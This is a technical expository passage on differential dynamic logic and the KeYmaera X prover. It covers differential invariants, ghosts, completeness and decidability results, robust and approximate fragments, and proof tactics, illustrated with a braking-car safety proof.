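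Unlike the mechanical steps, the invariant J and the test S do not come from axioms. Selvaraj and colleagues describe the loop invariant as provided by the user to KeYmaera X. The mechanical steps then check whatever the user provides. If the invariant is unsuitable or the test is too weak, one of the three obligations fails, so neither mistake can produce a false theorem.

The line between routine steps and ideas is less firm than this suggests, since J and S both came from failed proofs. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. They write that finding the conditions for safe control "requires design insights and creativity", and that most initial designs are wrong. Their algorithm takes a model with blanks in place of the invariant and the tests. One example is a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track, modelled with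 the same equations and clock as the car.

To fill the blanks, the algorithm treats controlling the train as a game. One player chooses between accelerating and braking and tries to keep the train safe forever. The states from which this player can win form the largest possible invariant. The loop is an obstacle here too, because unfolding it never ends. The algorithm therefore restricts the player to braking, so that many cycles amount to one long stretch of braking without a loop. Solving the equation for this stretch gives the train's invariant. The test for accelerating is then the condition that one cycle of acceleration preserves the invariant. Multiplying out this condition gives the car's test S with a strict inequality, because the train must stop before reaching the end.

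Considering only braking misses no safe states for the train, because if braking forever does not keep it safe, no other choice of pedals will. In other problems the controller has to switch between actions to stay safe, so considering only single actions held forever misses some safe states. Kabra and colleagues let the controller switch up to n times, which recovers more of these states as n grows. A person still has to supply the equations, the list of possible actions and the property to prove.

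## How can motion be reasoned about without solving its equations?

The car proof replaced each stretch of motion with its solution, which was possible because constant acceleration has a simple one. Air resistance makes the solution more complicated. A car braking against the air follows v' = −b − cv², where c is a constant that depends on the car's shape and weight. In the solution, the velocity contains a tangent and the position contains the logarithm of a cosine. Most nonlinear equations have no closed-form solution, meaning no formula built from familiar functions. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and their prey, are an example.

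A formula for the solution does not always help either. After the solution axiom is applied, the proof has to settle a statement about all durations r, and quantifier elimination can do this only for polynomials. Even x' = −x has the solution x·e^(−r), which is not a polynomial. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, point out that quantifier elimination is impossible once the language includes the exponential function. Arithmetic with sines and cosines, which appear when an aircraft flies a curve, is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every statement in it.

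The equations are much simpler than their solutions. Even with air resistance, the right-hand side is a polynomial. Loops posed a similar problem. One round of the car's controller is simple, but all possible sequences of rounds are not, so the loop rule looks at a single round. For motion, the counterpart of a single round is the rate of change at a single instant.

### Rates of change from the equations alone

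Let p be a polynomial in the variables x₁ to xₙ, which follow the equations xᵢ' = fᵢ(x). The *Lie derivative* of p is:

```
ṗ  =  ∂p/∂x₁ · f₁(x)  +  …  +  ∂p/∂xₙ · fₙ(x)
```

Here ∂p/∂xᵢ is the ordinary derivative of p with respect to xᵢ while the other variables stay fixed. In practice, one differentiates p with the sum and product rules and then replaces each x' by the right-hand side of its equation. For the braking car, v² becomes 2vv' and then −2bv. The result is a polynomial in the current values that equals the rate at which p changes along the motion.

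The rule for *differential invariants* compares two such rates:

```
Q ⊢ ṗ ≥ q̇
----------------------------------
p ≥ q  ⊢  [x' = f(x) & Q] p ≥ q
```

If p starts at least as large as q and never grows more slowly, it never falls below q. This follows from the mean value theorem. The rule also works with > in place of ≥ in the bottom line, and p = q stays true if p and q change at the same rate.

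The comparison of rates must hold everywhere in the evolution domain Q, so, as with loops, the proof may use starting assumptions only about constants such as b. Unlike in the loop rule, the proof also may not assume the invariant p ≥ q itself. Suppose x starts at 0 and follows x' = 1. The claim that x² ≤ 0 persists is false, because x leaves 0 immediately and x² becomes positive. But if the proof could assume x² ≤ 0, then x would be 0, the rate of x², which is 2x, would also be 0, and the false claim would follow.

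For the braking car, the proof must show that v² ≤ 2b(m − x) continues to hold under x' = v, v' = −b. The left side changes at the rate 2v·(−b), and the right side changes at the rate −2b·v. Both rates equal −2bv, so the inequality persists if it holds at the start. The earlier proof solved the equation, multiplied out a square and cancelled the shared terms.

With air resistance, the left side changes at the rate −2bv − 2cv³, and the right side still changes at −2bv. The domain guarantees v ≥ 0, so for any c ≥ 0 the left side falls at least as fast as the right, and the same condition continues to hold. The proof requires neither the solution, which involves tangents and logarithms, nor the value of the drag coefficient c.

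### Using one fact about the motion to prove another

The invariant of the car also contains v ≥ 0, which is part of the evolution domain. *Differential weakening* covers such cases:

```
Q ⊢ P
---------------------------
Γ ⊢ [x' = f(x) & Q] P
```

Since the motion never leaves Q, everything that follows from Q is true throughout. The rule discards the differential equation, so it is useful only if the domain contains enough information. A *differential cut* adds information to the domain:

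```
Γ ⊢ [x' = f(x) & Q] C        Γ ⊢ [x' = f(x) & Q ∧ C] P
--------------------------------------------------------
Γ ⊢ [x' = f(x) & Q] P
```

Once we have proved that C holds throughout the motion, we can add it to the domain and use it like a lemma to prove P. A cut removes no runs, because its left premise proves that the motion stays in C. Writing x ≤ m into the domain by hand did remove runs, which made the car's theorem worthless.

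Acceleration needs both rules. The controller has just checked the test S, the clock reads 0, and the car accelerates at rate A for at most ε seconds. We have to show v² ≤ 2b(m − x) during this time. A direct comparison of rates fails, because the left side now grows at 2Av while the right side shrinks. But S contained a reserve for the whole cycle, and the car uses up this reserve as the clock runs. At clock reading t there are ε − t seconds left, so we replace ε in S by ε − t:

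```
K  ≡  v² + (A + b)(A(ε − t)² + 2(ε − t)v)  ≤  2b(m − x)
```

K means that the car could accelerate for the rest of the cycle and still stop in time. The two sides change at these rates:

```
left:    2Av + (A + b)(−2A(ε − t) − 2v + 2A(ε − t))  =  2Av − 2(A + b)v  =  −2bv
right:   −2bv
```

They are equal again, so K is a differential invariant. At t = 0, K is the same formula as S, which the controller has checked. After a cut with K, weakening finishes the proof. Since A, b, v and ε − t are nonnegative, the extra term in K is also nonnegative, and v² ≤ 2b(m − x) follows.

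In the example from the earlier sections, both sides of K change at the same rate. When a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts accelerating exactly 54.35 metres from the line, both sides equal 543.5. After a quarter of a second both equal 492.875, and at the end of the cycle both equal 441.

### Adding a variable for the sake of the proof

Some true claims cannot be proved with these rules. Under x' = −x, a positive x shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so x > 0 stays true. A differential invariant would require the rate −x to be at least 0, but it is negative for every positive x. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018), an earlier conference paper by Platzer and Tan, notes that differential invariants and cuts alone cannot prove this claim.

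The proof works with a *differential ghost*, a new variable y that is not part of the system and follows an equation of our choice. We choose y' = y/2 and look at the product xy². Its rate of change is:

```
x'y² + 2xyy'  =  −xy² + 2xy · y/2  =  0
```

The product xy² never changes. Since x starts positive, we can choose the initial value y = 1/√x, which makes the product 1 at all times. A number whose product with a square is 1 must be positive, so x > 0 at all times. For example, if x starts at 4, y starts at 1/2, and by the time x has fallen to 1, y has risen to 1. The proof doesn't need the exponential function.

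The axiom behind this step is:

```
[x' = f(x) & Q] P   ↔   ∃y [x' = f(x), y' = a(x)y + b(x) & Q] P
```

The variable y must be new, and its equation must be linear in y, so a(x) and b(x) may not contain y. Without linearity, the ghost could cut the original motion short. For example, suppose x' = 1 starts from x = 0, and the forbidden ghost y' = y² is added, starting from y = 1. The ghost's solution 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the combined system has no solution that lasts until t = 1. In the combined system x < 1 would always be true, although x passes 1 in the original system.

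Adding hypothetical quantities, called ghosts, to a system can make it easier to reason about. Platzer and Tan compare ghosts to dark matter because they create relationships that did not exist before. Programmers have long done something similar, adding variables that record a program's earlier states so that they can write down an invariant. Platzer describes starting dL with solutions, then adding differential invariants, cuts and finally ghosts, which he called differential auxiliaries in 2012. The older rules remained available as alternatives.

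The ghost for x' = −x is one case of a general recipe. Suppose the rate of p is a multiple of p itself, ṗ = g·p, where g may be any polynomial. Then p = 0, p ≥ 0 and p > 0 all persist, and the ghost y' = −g·y compensates for the change in p. For p ≥ 0 and p > 0 it is enough that ṗ ≥ g·p. Platzer and Tan use the recipe for a nonlinear system in the plane:

```
u' = −w + (u/4)(1 − u² − w²)        w' = u + (w/4)(1 − u² − w²)
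```

The motion spirals towards the circle of radius 1 from every point except the origin. Let p be 1 − u² − w², which is positive inside the circle and zero on it. Its Lie derivative ṗ is −½(u² + w²)·p, a multiple of p. So a motion that starts inside the circle stays inside, and one that starts on the circle stays on it. The polynomial g is easy to find here because it is the quotient of ṗ by p.

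### When the first derivative is not enough

The rate of p need not be a multiple of p. For example, a weight on a spring with position x and velocity w follows x' = w, w' = −x in suitable units. The rate of x is w, which is not a multiple of x, but the rate of w is −x, so the second derivative of x is a multiple of x. If x and w are both zero, neither can ever change. If the weight passes through x = 0 with nonzero velocity, it leaves at once. So the weight stays at x = 0 if and only if x and w are both zero now.

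The *differential radical invariant* rule extends this to any number of derivatives. Write p⁽ⁱ⁾ for the result of taking the Lie derivative i times:

```
Γ, Q ⊢ p = 0 ∧ ṗ = 0 ∧ … ∧ p⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ = 0
Q ⊢ p⁽ᴺ⁾ = g₀·p + g₁·ṗ + … + g_(N−1)·p⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾
------------------------------------------------
Γ ⊢ [x' = f(x) & Q] p = 0
```

The second premise is a polynomial identity in which the N-th derivative of p is a sum of multiples of p and its earlier derivatives. Every later derivative is then also a sum of multiples of these. If p and its first N − 1 derivatives are zero at the start, all later derivatives are zero there too, so p stays zero. For the spring, N is 2.

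A suitable N always exists. The polynomials that we can write as sums of multiples of p, ṗ and so on up to some derivative form a set called an ideal. Each further derivative either belongs to the ideal, in which case the chain stops, or makes it larger. By a classical theorem of algebra, ideals of polynomials cannot keep growing forever. A computer finds N by testing after each derivative whether the next one belongs to the ideal. The known upper bounds on N are doubly exponential in roughly the square of the number of variables.

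The rule follows from the ghost axiom, so it does not have to be built into a prover as a separate assumption. p and its successive derivatives form a list in which each entry's rate of change is a sum of multiples of the entries. Platzer and Tan add up the squares of the entries and apply the recipe for ṗ ≥ g·p to the negative of that total. This takes only two ghosts however long the list is, whereas the number in their 2018 proof grew quadratically with its length.

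### Which questions the axioms settle

Platzer and Tan prove that dL's axioms are enough to prove or disprove any proposed invariant of polynomial differential equations, as long as the invariant is built from polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". An algorithm decides whether the proposed invariant holds.

Equations are the easier case. Equations joined by "and" or "or" can be combined into one, since p = 0 and q = 0 are both true exactly when p² + q² = 0, and at least one is true exactly when pq = 0. The radical rule then turns the claim that the combined equation stays true into a finite list of conditions on the starting state. For equations, this also works for claims that are not about invariants, such as whether p stays zero from one particular set of starting states.

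Inequalities require more axioms, which state that solutions exist for a short time, are unique and continuous, and can run backwards. The last addition is *real induction*. If a motion starts in P and does not stay there, there is a boundary moment between the time in P and the first departure. At this moment the motion is either still in P and about to leave, or already outside after having been in P until then. P is therefore an invariant exactly if neither can happen:

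```
∀x (P → [x' = f(x)] P)   ↔   ∀x (P → stays(P))  ∧  ∀x (¬P → came(¬P))
```

Here stays(P) means that the motion remains in P for some short time, and came(¬P) means that it was outside P for some short time before. Both are conditions on derivatives. Whether p ≥ 0 stays true for a moment depends only on the sign of the first nonzero term among p, ṗ, p̈ and so on, because that sign determines the direction in which p moves. If the first N terms are all zero, p remains zero. So each condition is a finite formula about polynomials, which quantifier elimination can decide.

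This gives another explanation of why x ≤ m is not an invariant of the braking car. At x = m, the quantity m − x is zero and its rate of change is −v, so any car moving forward there is a counterexample. The method also proves that x > 0 persists under x' = −x, without anyone having to devise a ghost. Only x = 0 needs checking, and every derivative is zero there, so no motion starting from a positive x can reach it.

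The journal version extends the theorem beyond polynomials to *Noetherian functions*. A function is Noetherian if it belongs to a finite list of functions whose derivatives are all polynomials in the variables and the functions on the list. The exponential function forms such a list by itself, and sine and cosine form one together. Every question of invariance is still provably equivalent to a question of arithmetic, but the arithmetic is now undecidable in general. The extension also allows proofs of more precise invariants. For example, the motion that starts on the circle at (1, 0) satisfies u = cos t and w = sin t, which gives its direction and speed, whereas the polynomial invariant gives only its path.

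### Checking an invariant is not finding one

The theorem applies once someone has proposed P. As with loops, the safety property itself is often not an invariant, so someone has to supply a stronger condition, such as K for the accelerating car. The rules verify K in two lines, but they don't indicate that ε should become ε − t. Platzer and Tan call finding succinct invariants the remaining practical challenge.

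Since an algorithm can check each candidate, a computer could in principle try all polynomial conditions in order of length until one works. This would take far too long for most systems, and it would never end if no polynomial condition is strong enough. KeYmaera X's automatic search uses more selective methods. Candidates can also come from numerical software. Qian and Platzer (2026) show in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* that, over a bounded time, dL can prove every enclosure of the solutions that passes a standard numerical test with some margin.

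Checking also has practical limits, because the general method can produce very large formulas. For the motion on the circle, Platzer and Tan's general method would work directly, but the polynomials gᵢ are too large to fit on a page. They instead prove first that the motion stays on the circle, add this fact to the domain by a cut, and then get a short proof of the exact solution.

### Proving that a motion arrives

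A diamond formula ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩P means that the motion reaches P at some moment without leaving Q first. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations*, describe three ways this can fail even when the motion seems to head toward P. The motion may get closer forever without arriving, as solutions of x' = −x do when they approach 0. It may have to leave Q to reach P. Or the solution may end before it reaches P.

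It is easy to overlook that a solution may not last long enough to reach the goal. The equation v' = −v² describes an object slowed down only by air resistance. From a positive initial velocity v₀, the solution v₀/(1 + v₀t) lasts forever. From v₀ = −1, it falls to minus infinity as t approaches 1, and no solution exists beyond that moment. Mathematicians call this *finite-time blow-up*. The negative case is physically meaningless, since the resistance would speed the object up, but the equation does not exclude it. If a larger model includes this equation with v₀ = −1, an argument that the model reaches its goal after 5 seconds fails, because the solution does not extend past 1 second.

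Tan and Platzer therefore prove separately that the solution lasts long enough and that the motion makes progress. Suppose a quantity starts at 0 and grows by at least 2 per second until it reaches 10. Then the clock cannot pass 5 while the goal is still ahead. This is a box claim, so all the rules for invariants apply to it. If the solution lasts longer than 5 seconds, it must have reached the goal. The proof that a solution lasts forever has the form:

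```
∀τ ⟨x' = f(x), t' = 1⟩ t > τ
```

To show that a solution lasts forever, one proves that the clock passes every time τ. The proof starts with the clock alone, which runs forever, and adds the other equations as ghosts. The usual ghost axiom applies only to linear equations because solutions of others might blow up. Tan and Platzer allow any equation if one proves a bound on the new variables' size or growth rate. For v' = −v², the derivative of v² is −2v³. This is negative as long as v is positive, and v > 0 persists by the recipe above with g = −v. So v² cannot grow, and the solution lasts forever.

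A solution that blows up can still reach its goal first. In one example, a spiral reaches its goal after about 0.31 time units and blows up at about 0.58. A proof in such a case has to show that the solution reaches the goal before it blows up.

When Tan and Platzer rebuilt published liveness arguments from five sources in dL, they found that many were unsound as stated, some because they assumed that solutions last forever. Another shortcut is to check that the motion stays in Q only until it reaches the goal P. This is valid only under extra conditions on the boundaries of the two regions, because the motion could leave Q at exactly the moment it enters P.

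No theorem for liveness is as strong as the one for invariants. Tan and Platzer show that their method can prove a solution lasts forever whenever dL can express the solution as a term. If terms are limited to polynomials, this result does not cover even x' = −x. They can still prove that its solution lasts forever by another route, because solutions of linear equations always do.

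## Can every true statement be proved?

An algorithm can decide whether a proposed condition is an invariant of a polynomial differential equation, but no algorithm can decide the validity of all dL formulas, and no proof system can prove all the valid ones. Researchers have therefore studied what causes these limits and which parts of dL they don't apply to.

### Whole numbers inside dL

dL cannot express everything one might want to know about a hybrid system. It has no probabilities, and *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) describes differential game logic as significantly more expressive. (If the players may stop a motion only at rational times, its expressive power drops to that of dL.) If we call dL fully expressive, we can only mean something narrower. It can describe which states any hybrid program reaches, and so it can state every invariant that a proof about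 a loop needs. The price is that a language able to describe any number of repetitions can also count:

```
nat(n)  ≡  ⟨x := 0; (x := x + 1)*⟩ x = n
```

This formula is true exactly when n is a whole number (0, 1, 2, and so on). Real arithmetic alone cannot define the whole numbers, which is why quantifier elimination can decide it. With `nat`, dL can express whole-number arithmetic, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. No sound proof system whose proofs a computer can check proves every true statement of that arithmetic.

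Even a short safety claim can be out of reach. Let p be a polynomial with integer coefficients:

```
[x := 0; y := 0; (x := x + 1 ∪ y := y + 1)*] p(x, y) ≠ 0
```

The program can reach every pair of whole numbers, so the claim is true exactly when p(x, y) = 0 has no whole-number solution. The same holds for polynomials with more variables. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial, whether such a solution exists. But if dL had a complete proof system, a computer could decide this by going through all proofs until it found one of the claim or its negation. So for any sound prover, there are safe programs of this kind that it cannot prove safe.

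Removing loops from the language does not help, because differential equations can count too. Platzer uses the equations of the weight on a spring, with a clock t. Written with assignments for the starting values, his formula amounts to:

```
⟨x := 0; w := 1; t := 0; {x' = w, w' = −x, t' = 1}⟩ (t = n ∧ x = 0)
```

From this initial state, x is the sine of t, which is zero at 0, π, 2π and so on. The formula is true exactly when n is one of these numbers, which form a copy of the whole numbers scaled by π.

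### What remains once differential equations are settled

Stephen Cook faced a similar problem with Hoare's logic in the 1970s. He asked what the logic could prove given every truth about the program's data, which are usually whole numbers. A logic is *relatively complete* if it can prove every true statement about programs from those truths. In hybrid programs the data are real numbers, whose arithmetic is already decidable, so assuming its truths adds nothing. If dL were complete relative to real arithmetic, it would be complete outright, which is impossible.

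Platzer therefore proved that dL is complete relative to a logic that covers part of the dynamics, the *first-order logic of differential equations* (FOD). FOD consists of real arithmetic plus formulas [x' = f(x)]F in which F contains no programs. Completeness relative to FOD means that every valid dL formula can be proved from valid FOD formulas. Platzer first proved this in 2008, and *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer 2012) gives a simpler version.

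The hard part is to express a loop in a formula that contains no loops. A run of the car may consist of any number of control cycles, but a formula has only finitely many variables. Platzer encodes a list of real numbers as a single real number by interleaving their binary digits. For example, 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.100111, and reading every other digit recovers each number. The usual method for whole numbers uses powers of primes, which fails here because real numbers have no unique prime factors. Picking out a digit requires powers of two, which FOD obtains from the differential equation x' = x·ln 2. "The car can get from state ω to state ν" then becomes "some number encodes a list of states from ω to ν, where each state after the first follows from the previous one by one control cycle."

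As a result, the loop rule always has an invariant available. The loop preserves the claim `[car] x ≤ m`, because if no run from the current state crosses the line, no run crosses it after one more cycle either. FOD can express this claim, so we can use it as the invariant. But proving that it holds at the start means proving the original theorem in an encoded form. The earlier invariant, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), is useful because we can check it with arithmetic.

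An *oracle* is an imagined device that correctly answers every question of a certain kind. With an oracle for FOD, dL's proof rules would decide every formula with no free variables. No computer program can be this oracle, because FOD contains the sine encoding. The theorem thus shows that the difficulty lies in the differential equations, and that loops, choices, and their interaction with motion add nothing that is harder to prove in principle.

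### Replacing motion by small steps

Platzer's 2012 paper also proves the opposite reduction, from hybrid systems to programs without differential equations. The reduction uses Euler's method, which follows a motion in short steps. In each step of length h, the program `x := x + h·f(x)` moves x as if its rate of change, f(x), stayed constant.

Euler steps introduce errors. For example, x' = y, y' = −x describes circular motion, in which x² + y² never changes. An Euler step of length h multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², so the computed path spirals outwards however small h is. Suppose the motion starts on the circle of radius 1 and we want to show that x² + y² stays below 1.1. Steps of length 0.009 are short enough for 10 time units but not for 11, and 100 time units need steps about ten times shorter. With any fixed step length, the computed value eventually exceeds 1.1, so no step length works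 for all time.

Checking that all sufficiently fine approximations satisfy a claim is not enough either. Take the false claim that, starting from x = 1 and y = 0, x² + y² is greater than 1 whenever x ≤ 0. Every Euler path satisfies it because of the outward drift, while the true motion stays exactly on the circle. Platzer's axiom therefore demands a margin. Written partly in words, it is:

```
[x' = f(x)] F  ↔  ∀t≥0 ∃ε>0 ∃h₀>0 ∀h (0 < h < h₀  →
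                     [(x := x + h·f(x))*] (up to time t, x is inside F by a margin ε))
```

The step length may depend on the time limit t, which compensates for the growing error. F has to be *open*, meaning that it excludes its boundary, as with x² + y² < 1.1. A condition that includes its boundary, such as x² + y² ≤ 1, can be reduced to weaker, open conditions, because the motion satisfies it exactly when, for every positive distance, it stays within that distance of the disc. All other conditions of real arithmetic are combinations of these two cases.

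With this axiom added, every valid dL formula has a proof from valid formulas about discrete programs. Platzer sums up the two theorems as "hybrid = continuous = discrete". In *Logical Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Platzer (2012) adds that they show computers can, in principle, reason about continuous motion even though they work in discrete steps. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) extends these results to systems that run in parallel and exchange messages, and *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (2023) proves both kinds of relative completeness for a Hoare-style logic.

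Alternating between the two reductions cannot replace the oracle. A claim about motion becomes a claim about loops, which becomes a claim about motion again, and the process never reaches arithmetic. Platzer points out that only an approximation of one side can break this cycle. The reduced formulas can also be needlessly complicated. For the circle, the rule for differential invariants proves x² + y² ≤ 1 in one line, because the rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0. The discrete reduction requires a statement about all tolerances, all time limits and all sufficiently small steps.

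### Claims that survive small changes

In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) found a large part of dL that needs no oracle. They start by observing that some statements require more precision than any measurement could provide. For instance, −x² ≥ x² is true at x = 0 and false at every other value, however close to 0.

Their *robust* fragment excludes such statements by restricting where each kind of inequality may appear. All of a formula's claims must use strict inequalities (>), and all of its assumptions must use weak ones (≥). The same rule applies to tests inside programs. A test in a box counts as an assumption, and a test in a diamond is part of the claim, because `⟨?Q⟩P` means Q ∧ P. A controller in a diamond formula therefore cannot test whether x = v, which no real sensor could confirm, but it can test whether x is within 0.1 of v.

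Abou El Wafa and Platzer consider the loss small, since the difference between x > 0 and x ≥ 0 has no practical significance. A modeller still has to take some care, because if the car's domain v ≥ 0 becomes v > 0, the domain is initially false for a parked car and the car can never start. Writing v > −0.1 avoids this. Variables in a "for all" also need bounded ranges, so a theorem can cover all braking powers between 4 and 8, for example, but not every positive one.

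If a claim in the fragment is true in some state, it is also true in all states close enough to it, because a slightly different start leads to a slightly different position after the same time, and a strict inequality leaves room for the difference. This room makes a proof possible. For example, a proof that 1.9 < x² < 2.1 has a solution can use x = 1.4. The equation x² = 2 also has a solution, but no fraction solves it, so the solution can't be written as a term of dL.

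Loops need a further argument, which this example illustrates:

```
∀x (0.01 ≤ x ≤ 1  →  ⟨(x := 2x)*⟩ x > 1)
```

Each starting value needs a certain number of doublings to get past 1, and nearby values need no more than that. Because the range is bounded and includes its endpoints, one number is enough for all of them. Here it is 7, so the proof can replace the loop with at most seven rounds. Had the assumption been 0 < x ≤ 1, with a strict inequality, the formula would still be valid, but starting values closer and closer to zero would need more and more rounds. (dL can prove that version too, using the rule that measures progress towards a goal.)

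For motion, Abou El Wafa and Platzer again use Euler steps and have the program track the error. If m bounds how fast the state changes and ℓ bounds how strongly that rate depends on the state, a step of size h turns an error of ε into at most (1 + hℓ)ε + ℓmh²/2. The goal must then be true everywhere within the accumulated error of the computed state. This turns the motion into a loop, which is then reduced to a fixed number of rounds, so only real arithmetic remains. Their main theorem is that every valid reachability statement in the fragment has a proof, even if there is no bound on how long the system may run or how many times its loops may repeat.

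*δ-decidability* also relies on tolerance, but here the user chooses a positive error δ, and the algorithm may answer a version of the question changed by up to δ. The algorithm always finishes on bounded problems, but an answer of "reachable" may be true only of the changed version. In the robust fragment, formulas keep their exact meaning and nobody chooses a δ, but the search for a proof may never end. For example, the sine motion touches 1 but never gets above it. If asked whether it gets above 1, a δ-procedure can answer that it does, up to the tolerance, while a proof search in robust dL runs forever because the claim is false and has no proof.

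### Safety over unlimited time

The result does not cover the car's safety theorem, which has the form `[car] x ≤ m`, because the theorem has a loop inside a box and the fragment allows boxes only around loop-free programs with bounded motion. Changing ≤ to < would not help. In the counting example above, p takes only integer values, so p ≠ 0 is equivalent to the strict inequality p² > 1/2. The claim is then stable, but no proof system can prove all true claims of this kind.

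*Unsafety*, on the other hand, is a reachability claim. The faulty controller from the car proof accelerates whenever braking now would still stop the car in time. Making the inequality in its test strict rules out one counterexample, the car parked exactly at the line. The other counterexample, the car moving at 20 metres per second, remains one if the car starts 41 metres from the line instead of 40. The claim that some permitted run crosses the line is therefore true and robust, and a systematic search will eventually prove it. The search is not guaranteed to find a proof that the correct controller is safe, although the earlier proof shows that one exists.

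Even where a proof must exist, the theorem does not limit how long it takes to find. The reachability version of the counting example belongs to the fragment:

```
⟨x := 0; y := 0; (x := x + 1 ∪ y := y + 1)*⟩ p(x, y)² < 1/2
```

The statement is true exactly when p(x, y) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. We cannot compute in advance how long the search might take. If we could, we would know there is no solution once that time had passed without finding one, which would contradict Matiyasevich's theorem. When the strict opposite of a claim also belongs to the fragment, a computer can search for proofs of both at once. This search ends if either statement is valid, but Abou El Wafa and Platzer note that it is generally difficult to know whether one of them is.

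Their method leaves only arithmetic without quantifiers, for which the amount of computation grows exponentially, whereas for full quantifier elimination it grows doubly exponentially. But many Euler steps and loop rounds can make the formulas very long. Abou El Wafa and Platzer have not yet built the method into KeYmaera X, and they leave questions about robust safety to future work.

### Sine, exponential and other functions

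Many models contain non-polynomial functions such as sine, which make real arithmetic undecidable. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (Platzer and Qian, 2025) recovers much of the lost decidability by restricting every quantifier to a bounded interval and allowing approximations.

Each function is defined by a differential equation that dL can already reason about. The exponential function is the solution of x' = x that starts at 1. Sine is the first component of the solution of x' = y, y' = −x that starts at x = 0 and y = 1. A *differentially defined* function is any function of one variable defined this way by polynomial differential equations with rational starting values. One finite list of axioms covers all these functions, whereas earlier methods needed new axioms for every function, and users had to trust each axiom.

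Given a formula φ and an error δ, Platzer and Qian compute two formulas of ordinary real arithmetic, one stronger than φ and one weaker. Both replace the special functions with polynomial approximations. The stronger formula requires φ to be true for every value within δ of the approximation, and the weaker one requires this for at least one. dL can prove that the stronger formula implies φ and that φ implies the weaker one.

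One example is the statement that sin x exceeds a given number c for some x between 0 and 1. On this interval, the polynomial x − x³/6 differs from sin x by less than 0.01 and has a maximum of about 0.833.

| c | Stronger formula (0.823 > c) | Weaker formula (0.843 > c) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | true | true | sin x exceeds c |
| 0.84 | false | true | undecided |
| 0.85 | false | false | sin x never exceeds c |

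Adding the term x⁵/120 to the approximation settles the undecided case. It raises the largest value to about 0.8417 and reduces the error to less than 0.001, which is enough to prove that sin x exceeds 0.84.

The method also works for formulas with open parameters. Platzer and Qian's example is the search for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity whose decrease along the motion shows that a system is stable. One proof can establish that a whole range of parameter values works, whereas earlier approximate methods could only decide statements without open parameters.

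If a true statement uses only strict inequalities, the stronger formula is true for some small enough δ, so dL can prove the original statement. With weak inequalities, such a δ may not exist. For example, sin x ≥ 1 holds for some x between 0 and 2, but only at x = π/2. The weaker formula is then true and the stronger one false for every δ, so making δ smaller never settles whether the original statement is true.

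## What does KeYmaera X do by itself, and what must a person supply?

The completeness results establish which proofs exist, but a person or a program still has to find them. In KeYmaera X, a much larger body of code searches for proof steps, and a small kernel checks each one. When the search fails, a person can add the missing step, and the kernel checks it in the same way.

### A kernel with one substitution rule

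Provers usually store an axiom as a *schema*, a pattern with infinitely many instances. The assignment axiom from the car proof, `[x := e] P(x) ↔ P(e)`, is a schema because e can be any term and P any formula. Some instances are unsound, so a prover that works with schemata needs code to reject them, and in the older KeYmaera this code was spread over many rules. Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, stores each axiom as one concrete formula instead:

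```
[x := f] p(x)  ↔  p(f)
```

The symbols f and p are placeholders. A single rule, *uniform substitution*, replaces a placeholder everywhere in the formula at once. For example, we can replace f by x + 1 and p(·) by "· ≠ y", where the dot marks the place of p's argument:

```
[x := x + 1] x ≠ y  ↔  x + 1 ≠ y
```

This is a correct instance. Now suppose we replace p(·) by "· ≠ x" instead:

```
[x := x + 1] x ≠ x  ↔  x + 1 ≠ x
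```

The left side is always false and the right side is always true, because the x in "· ≠ x" means the value after the assignment on the left but the value before it on the right. The kernel rejects this substitution as a *clash* because a replacement may not introduce a variable where a program or quantifier has given that variable a new meaning. The rule does not apply to an x that comes from the argument of p, so the first instance is allowed.

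To apply this test, the kernel must determine which variables a program reads and writes, which is easy to get wrong. In `[x := 1 ∪ y := 2] x ≥ 1`, the initial value of x matters even though the program contains an assignment to x, because x keeps that value if the program takes the second branch. Under Platzer's definition, the initial value can therefore be ignored only if every path through the program overwrites it. In the new design, all such reasoning is in the code for substitution and renaming, and adding an axiom means copying a formula into a list.

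*KeYmaera X* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the resulting kernel has about 1,700 lines and 49 axioms. According to the KeYmaera X project page, it has since grown to about 2,000 lines, about 3 percent of the size of the older KeYmaera's trusted core. Researchers have also checked the soundness proof of the axioms in general-purpose proof assistants, as a later section describes.

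Inside the program, a proved statement is a data object called a *proof certificate*. Only the kernel can create one, and other code can only read it. The parser, which reads the user's file, is outside the kernel, but a faulty parser could cause the prover to prove a different formula from the one in the file. KeYmaera X therefore prints the formula, reads the printout back in and checks that the two versions agree. The printed formula is the one that counts as proved, so the user can compare it with the intended one.

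### Proofs as short programs

Building a proof from single axioms would be extremely tedious. A *tactic* is a script that applies many of them, and KeYmaera X has its own language for tactics, which Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Bellerophon* (2017), describe. In slightly simplified syntax, a script for the car looks like this, where J is the invariant v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x):

```
implyR(1);                  /* assume the starting conditions           */
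loop(J, 1); <(              /* induction with J leaves three goals      */
  QE,                       /* J is true at the start                   */
  QE,                       /* J implies x ≤ m                          */
  unfold; <(                /* one round preserves J, for each pedal:   */
    solve(1); QE,           /*   accelerating                           */
    solve(1); QE ) )        /*   braking                                */
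```

A semicolon runs one tactic after another, and `<( … )` assigns one tactic to each open goal. The number 1 refers to the first formula to the right of the ⊢ sign. `unfold` takes programs apart until it reaches a loop or a differential equation, `solve` replaces a differential equation with its solution, and `QE` calls quantifier elimination. Only J requires thought from the person writing the script.

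With air resistance, `solve` no longer works. If the car accelerates with v' = A − cv², we can use the condition K from the section on motion, in which the reserve for the control cycle shrinks as the clock runs. The line for accelerating becomes:

```
dC(K, 1); <( dW(1); QE,  dI(1) )
```

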